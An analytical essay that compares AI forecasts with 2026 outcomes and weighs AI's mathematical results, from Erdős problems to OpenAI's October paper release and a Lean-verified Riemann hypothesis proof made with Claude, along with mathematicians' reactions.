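When a forecast gives a number and a date, observers can't quietly change the standard later. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared such forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

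| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
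| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers, median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about the first two, so the typical forecast was even further off. The last forecast, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, was wrong by almost 28 years. Todd had given such a result only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

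Todd blames his errors partly on how he read benchmark scores. He now considers a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, which looks tiny, as large a step as one from 10 to 20 per cent, because both are doublings. He also wrongly expected progress to slow towards its earlier rate.

Todd suggests that what company leaders expected within six months usually took between six and 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a worse record for AI's boldest forecasters. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by August came true, and the failures included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site has no named author and deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are probably less accurate than most.

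*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was also too fast, but by less than many of its critics expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later put it at about 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, something the scenario placed 12 months away would take 16. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

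Forecasts for 2025 alone were much better. In a survey reported by Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The median was 12.6 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on one of cybersecurity. According to Todd, most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

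## How impressive are AI's mathematical results of 2026?

In December 2024 the typical AI researcher expected a machine to solve a famous open problem in about 2054, so the results of 2026 came as a surprise. The forecast may have been wrong because the machines were better than expected or because the problems were easier than they looked. To tell which, we need to know who had tried the problems before, how much help the machines had, and what mathematicians think of the answers.

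### What an open problem measures

An open problem is a precise question that nobody has answered yet. Testing a machine on one avoids two of the difficulties with exams. The model can't have memorised a solution, because there is none, and nobody has to choose which people to compare it with, because the human baseline is everyone who tried and failed.

We seldom know how many people have tried to solve a problem, because mathematicians publish their proofs and rarely mention the months they spent on ideas that led nowhere. If every serious attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the problem will still be open 95 per cent of the time after one attempt, about 60 per cent of the time after ten independent attempts (0.95^10), and about 0.6 per cent of the time after a hundred. So if a hundred experts have failed, the problem is almost certainly harder than a 5 per cent chance per attempt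 implies, but if only one or two people have looked at it, it could be fairly easy. Even a hundred failures don't always mean that a problem is hard, since people in one field learn much the same methods and may all lack an idea that is routine in another.

An open problem also has no answer key and no agreed score for solving it. Epoch AI runs a benchmark of unsolved problems and, according to its *About FrontierMath*, relies on mathematicians to sort them into tiers by significance. Because the list is fixed, readers can also count the problems a system fails to solve. Without knowing how many problems of the same kind it failed to solve, it is hard to say from a few good results how capable a system is.

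### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered through his papers and talks. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, and according to Quanta Magazine, he hoped that modern methods would resolve the obscure ones and leave a core of hard, interesting problems. Erdős had stated some so loosely that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, before AI had much to do with it, the status of 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved". Some had been solved years earlier, but nobody had told Bloom.

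"Open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive overlooked this and announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found published papers that already contained the answers. Bloom objected, and the executive deleted his post. Finding a forgotten paper that uses different terminology is useful, and people are bad at it, but it is a feat of searching. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, about 100 more problems were marked "solved" between that October and early 2026, mostly through searches of this kind.

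In a later, better result, an AI system solved Erdős problem 728 more or less autonomously, according to Tao, who wrote that nobody had found the same result in the literature. But he added that the system had received some feedback on its first attempt, that users of the Erdős problems site had had to reconstruct what Erdős meant, and that similar results with similar proofs already existed.

Tao called many of the early AI solutions "cheap wins". As he pointed out in remarks reported by The Decoder, the Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and hardly anyone had seriously studied many of the easier ones. Such a solution is still a new theorem, but perhaps only one mathematician had tried the problem before, and only briefly. Other problems on the site get expert attention. When a contributor named van Doorn posted progress on one of them, Tao questioned the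 argument later that day, but van Doorn convinced him, according to Quanta Magazine.

Scientific American's judgement at the time, that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems, soon became out of date. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many strong mathematicians had worked on the question since Erdős posed it in 1946, so it was clearly a hard problem. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten more results, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The Navier–Stokes result, which used 10,000 agents, came in September.

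### Hundreds of results in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, from a model it had not made public. A single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). This means nobody steered the model away from bad ideas partway through, which was one of the kinds of help on Tao's list.

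*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the most useful breakdown of the release, which it reviewed in the first four days.

| Feature of the October release | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a full or partial result | 372 |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | a further 27% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
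| Results that are counterexamples | 21% |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 |

Nearly four in five of the 372 results were general proofs, which have to cover every case. If most had been counterexamples, critics could have attributed the release to fast searching, because a single number can refute a claim about all whole numbers and computers have always been good at searching through candidates.

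A Lean proof removes doubt about the reasoning but leaves one job to people, who have to read the formal statement and confirm that it is the problem they care about. Sometimes this takes minutes. For the release's most famous theorem the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definitions. (The share of results with Lean proofs varies a little between sources. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) puts it at about a third. OpenAI had said that it would keep adding formal proofs, so the two counts may refer to different days.)

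There were three withdrawals and fourteen repairs. A repair rate of a few per cent within days of release seems normal for work at this level. Published mathematics written by people also contains mistakes. When the start-up Axiom Math translated into formal language the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 small, correctable errors in 47 published papers. More errors may turn up in the release's proofs that have no Lean version, and errors could spread because some papers in the release depend on others. The 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, uses two other new results from the release.

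Henry Wilton, who had cared for years about more than a dozen of the problems, complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it selects problems or how often its attempts fail. He is right about selection but was too harsh about failures, since OpenAI did publish the number attempted. It succeeded on 372 of 4,000 problems, or 9.3 per cent. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45 per cent. Without knowing how OpenAI chose either set of problems, we can't tell whether the October set was harder, so we can't treat either rate as the model's general chance of solving an open problem. OpenAI also published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

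### A few thousand dollars a theorem

The average result used as much compute as about three hours of the most expensive ChatGPT subscription's reasoning mode, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, into $100 to $1,000. Those are the costs of the successes. If each failure cost the same, dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives

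$100 / 0.093 ≈ $1,100 and $1,000 / 0.093 ≈ $10,800

per result. Counting only the 234 or so problems that the model fully solved, the range rises to about $1,700 to $17,000.

Failed attempts may well have cost more than successful ones, since agents tend to run longer when they fail. There were about 9.75 failures for each success. If a failed attempt cost three times as much as a successful one, each result cost roughly $3,000 to $30,000. These figures exclude the cost of training the model.

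$10,800 pays a specialist for about 108 hours at $100 an hour, or less than three working weeks. Mathematicians commonly spend longer than that on one paper, and their failed attempts also cost money, so the model was probably cheaper than people even at the upper estimates of its cost, and it was certainly easier to use. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the new procedure with some bitterness. You find a conjecture that a respected mathematician cared enough to write down, paste it into a public model with a few words of encouragement, and wait an hour or two.

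The averages include at least one theorem that was very expensive to produce. OpenAI said that its result on the Riemann zeta function didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed far more than three hours of compute. The Navier–Stokes result reportedly cost $10 million, enough to pay for more than 900 results like those in the October release at $10,800 each.

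Checking and understanding the results takes additional time. Wilton expected going through the proofs of the problems he cares about to take months, partly because the quality of the writing varied so much. Checking, at least, is getting faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents needed 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of formal code, and that by 9 November the company could do it in 30 hours.

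### The Riemann hypothesis

The expensive theorem concerns a problem Bernhard Riemann raised in 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. He studied a function, zeta, whose inputs are complex numbers, each with a real and an imaginary part. The inputs at which zeta equals zero determine how far the count of primes can differ from a simple formula. Some of these zeros are well understood, and all the others have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always ½.

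In October, OpenAI's model proved that the real part of every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function is at most 7/8 and so, by symmetry, at least 1/8. Before then, mathematicians had ruled out only narrow ranges near 0 and 1 that shrink as the imaginary part grows. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. If we ignore some slowly growing factors, the October theorem limits the error in the formula for counting those primes to about 10^21, or 5 per cent of the total. The full Riemann hypothesis limits it to about 10^12, less than a billionth of the total. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought of a theorem like October's as science fiction, but it still fell far short of the Riemann hypothesis.

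In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a related bound. On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the Riemann zeta function that describe, for example, the primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

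Alpöge himself is our source for how he and Claude divided the work. He had planned since his student days to spend decades on the problem, and had learned whatever tools he thought it might need. In the autumn he had two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the search to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He says Claude far outpaced him from there.

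Alpöge gives one example of Claude's part. The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who dealt with an analogue of the hypothesis in a different number system. Stepanov built a function that equals zero many times over at each of certain points, as x³ does at 0. This repetition is hard to imitate with whole numbers, because it would mean something like differentiating them. Claude suggested a chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which supplies a little of the missing repetition. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, it proposed a chain of length √X. Alpöge expected this to astonish his colleagues, and says there were dozens of such moments. He works for the company that makes Claude, so he has a stake in how its work is seen, but he is also giving up much of the credit for what he most wanted to do.

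It is hard to say how much Claude could have done without Alpöge. Claude failed in August and succeeded with him in November, but in between Anthropic's models had improved and OpenAI had published its October papers. Alpöge recognised one of OpenAI's arguments as a version of Stepanov's without the repetition, and his timeline begins on the day those papers were released. Any of these could have made the difference. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone, because in the Riemann proof Claude worked with an expert who already had a promising idea. Few experts have such an idea or access to a company's unreleased models.

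Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. Rubinstein checked it on computers at the University of Waterloo and describes the process in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He compiled every file, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the proof through Lean's core checker and a second, independently written checker. All the checks had passed by 21 November. Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which passed six checkers.

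Mathematicians could be certain that the hypothesis was true before anyone could fully explain why. Alpöge admits that he announced the proof without having mastered much of the mathematics around it. Rubinstein began writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long, but it still relied on the Lean proof for the central inequality. It reduced that inequality to thirteen simpler claims, which it didn't prove.

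### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

A few spectacular theorems could be a biased sample, like the results that companies choose to announce. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tried to avoid this bias by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them, then counting how many of the top 100 had been solved. In the six months before December 2026, 32 were solved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent pace is about sixteen times the record.

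Ranking by mentions largely answers the objection about easy wins, because if hundreds of papers mention a problem, many specialists know about it and some will have tried to solve it. The ranking doesn't measure difficulty, though, since papers may mention a conjecture often because it is useful to assume or easy to state, and a very hard question in a small field will rank low. The count also includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, as Alpöge did, so it measures how fast mathematics is progressing with AI more than what AI does alone.

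Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade. The AI share agrees with the 21 per cent in OpenAI's release. Any advantage machines have over people in mathematics doesn't seem to come mainly from finding counterexamples.

### New ideas or old tricks?

Many mathematicians would admire a proof less if it only combined methods that other people had invented. By that standard, OpenAI's zeta paper is hard to judge. It runs to 199 pages and contains a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after certain multiples are removed. But it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote an observer who saw little in it that was original. The number theorist Frank Calegari, however, considered it a powerful halfway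 step that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had assumed that any method powerful enough to get partway would also prove the full hypothesis, and they were wrong whether or not the method was new.

Roman Sauer reacted more favourably, calling the solutions OpenAI's model found to two problems "deeply creative". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, he writes that he has one favourite trick, which replaces a smooth space with a different kind of object borrowed from another field. It had worked several times where he didn't expect it to. The model used this trick, and two papers that came out of it, to solve the two problems, which were very different from each other.

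Sauer knew better than anyone that the model hadn't invented the trick, so he admired the model for seeing where it would work. Calling that "creative" seems fair, because we use the word the same way for people. Sauer repeats the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks each and keep reusing them. A person who connected two distant fields with somebody else's tool would get a good deal of credit. She would also have had to spend years learning both fields, whereas a language model has read the papers of every field. Breadth is therefore less remarkable in a model than in a person, although no earlier model had used its breadth this way. The √X suggestion, as Alpöge describes it, is more impressive, because an expert hadn't expected the step and didn't recognise it from elsewhere.

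Some of the AI companies' most hostile critics accept that AI can do impressive mathematics. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September against the way the companies were behaving (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They wrote that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but that the companies' goals have diverged from those of mathematicians. Critics have no motive to exaggerate what the companies' products can do, so their assessment is stronger evidence than the companies' own statements.

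### Theorems and understanding

The declaration's complaint rests on the view that the product of mathematics is, as the geometer Bill Thurston wrote, "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) takes this as his motto and gives an example from his own career as a mathematician. His second-best theorem takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right, and the preliminaries are even easier. All the value lay in finding the right setup, and nobody would guess that from the length or difficulty of the proof.

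A mathematician who had left academia for a start-up announced his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped that some young mathematician would take it up, but later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive. Something similar could happen on a larger scale after October. A student who spends two years finding a readable proof of a theorem that OpenAI's model has already proved may get much less credit than she would have got in September, even if hers is the first proof that anybody learns from.

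The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton go much further, calling OpenAI's 722 papers industrial pollution. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) builds on an argument they made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that a proof becomes accepted knowledge through a social process in which people read it, criticise it, simplify it and use it. In their view, solving without understanding produces "dead logical artifacts". They also argue that human attention is scarce and that flooding the literature with unreadable manuscripts uses it up.

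They are right that posting a proof doesn't make it part of what mathematicians know, and hundreds of papers in one day would strain any field. But Lean proofs let people spend less attention on finding errors and more on the ideas. Other work also seems to be building on the results. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta theorem, a follow-up by others appeared within days, and Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis has a common origin with one of OpenAI's arguments. In five days, a few people and a model cut the Lean proof of the hypothesis to a small fraction of its length. Simplifying proofs was one of the jobs that DeMillo and Lipton's social process was supposed to do.

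Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, takes a middle position that seems more reasonable. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all the papers could do many new things with them, and he sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central. He adds that anyone happy to leave the understanding and applications to AI models as well won't find this reason persuasive.

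### Who chose the questions?

Nearly all the problems that AI solved in 2026 were ones people had already judged worth solving. Anderson calls a published list of open problems a bullseye painted on a field. Wilton similarly describes such problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that gets its value from those mathematicians. When a model settles a famous conjecture, we are partly admiring the judgement of whoever saw that the question was a good one.

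In the collection of reactions, Nicholas Williams says that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. The October release is almost no evidence about whether a model can do that, because OpenAI supplied the questions. This doesn't make the solutions less impressive, just as answering Riemann's question would be no less impressive because Riemann posed it. But it does limit what we can infer about the model. We expect a great human problem-solver to have good taste in problems because she usually had to choose which ones to spend her life on, while a model given 4,000 problems doesn't have to choose.

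A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied by imagining G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent Hardy pages of strange new identities. The complaint is a weak objection to the worth of the results, because mathematicians had been asking these questions in print for decades. It makes more sense as an objection to how OpenAI answered them, all at once and without warning people who had built careers on them.

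### The 2026 results on the four judgements

| | Early Erdős solutions | October release | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress over earlier machines | Real but modest | Very large | Very large, with an expert's help |
| Rank among people | Often unclear | Above anyone in number and range | Above everyone who had tried, as a pair |
| Evidence of other abilities | Little | Strong within mathematics | Hard to separate from Alpöge's |
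| Worth of the result | Mostly small | High but uneven | Very high |

The entries on progress are the easiest to defend. In July 2025, the best models solved five of six olympiad problems meant for school pupils. Fifteen months later, a model solved more than 200 previously unsolved problems. A single agent did most of this in a few hours, so a huge amount of computing can't explain the progress.

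No person has ever settled as many open questions across as many branches of mathematics as the model has. The comparison is less one-sided on individual problems, because the model made no progress on roughly 3,600 of the problems, and we don't know how many of those a good specialist could solve given a year. Xiaolei Wu, who found that almost all the major open problems in his part of group theory had been settled overnight, noted with relief that the Whitehead conjecture was still open.

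The release is far stronger evidence of other abilities than a win at Go. One model worked across seventeen branches of mathematics, and nobody had built it for any one of these problems, although OpenAI may have trained it heavily on mathematics in general. But some of the inferences we would make about a person still fail. We would expect someone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis to be able to give a decent lecture on it. When Alpöge had the proof written out in ordinary mathematical prose, the result ran to more than 250,000 pages and began with the trivial observation that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½.

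Nobody has much practical use for these theorems yet. Aaronson knew of no direct application for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and scanners perform constantly, but for a trillion data points the saving is less than a billionth. The zeta theorem means that a standard test for whether a number is prime no longer needs random choices, but the random version was already fast. The theorems matter much more within mathematics. For decades, number theorists have written papers that assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, and the theorems in those papers no longer need that assumption.
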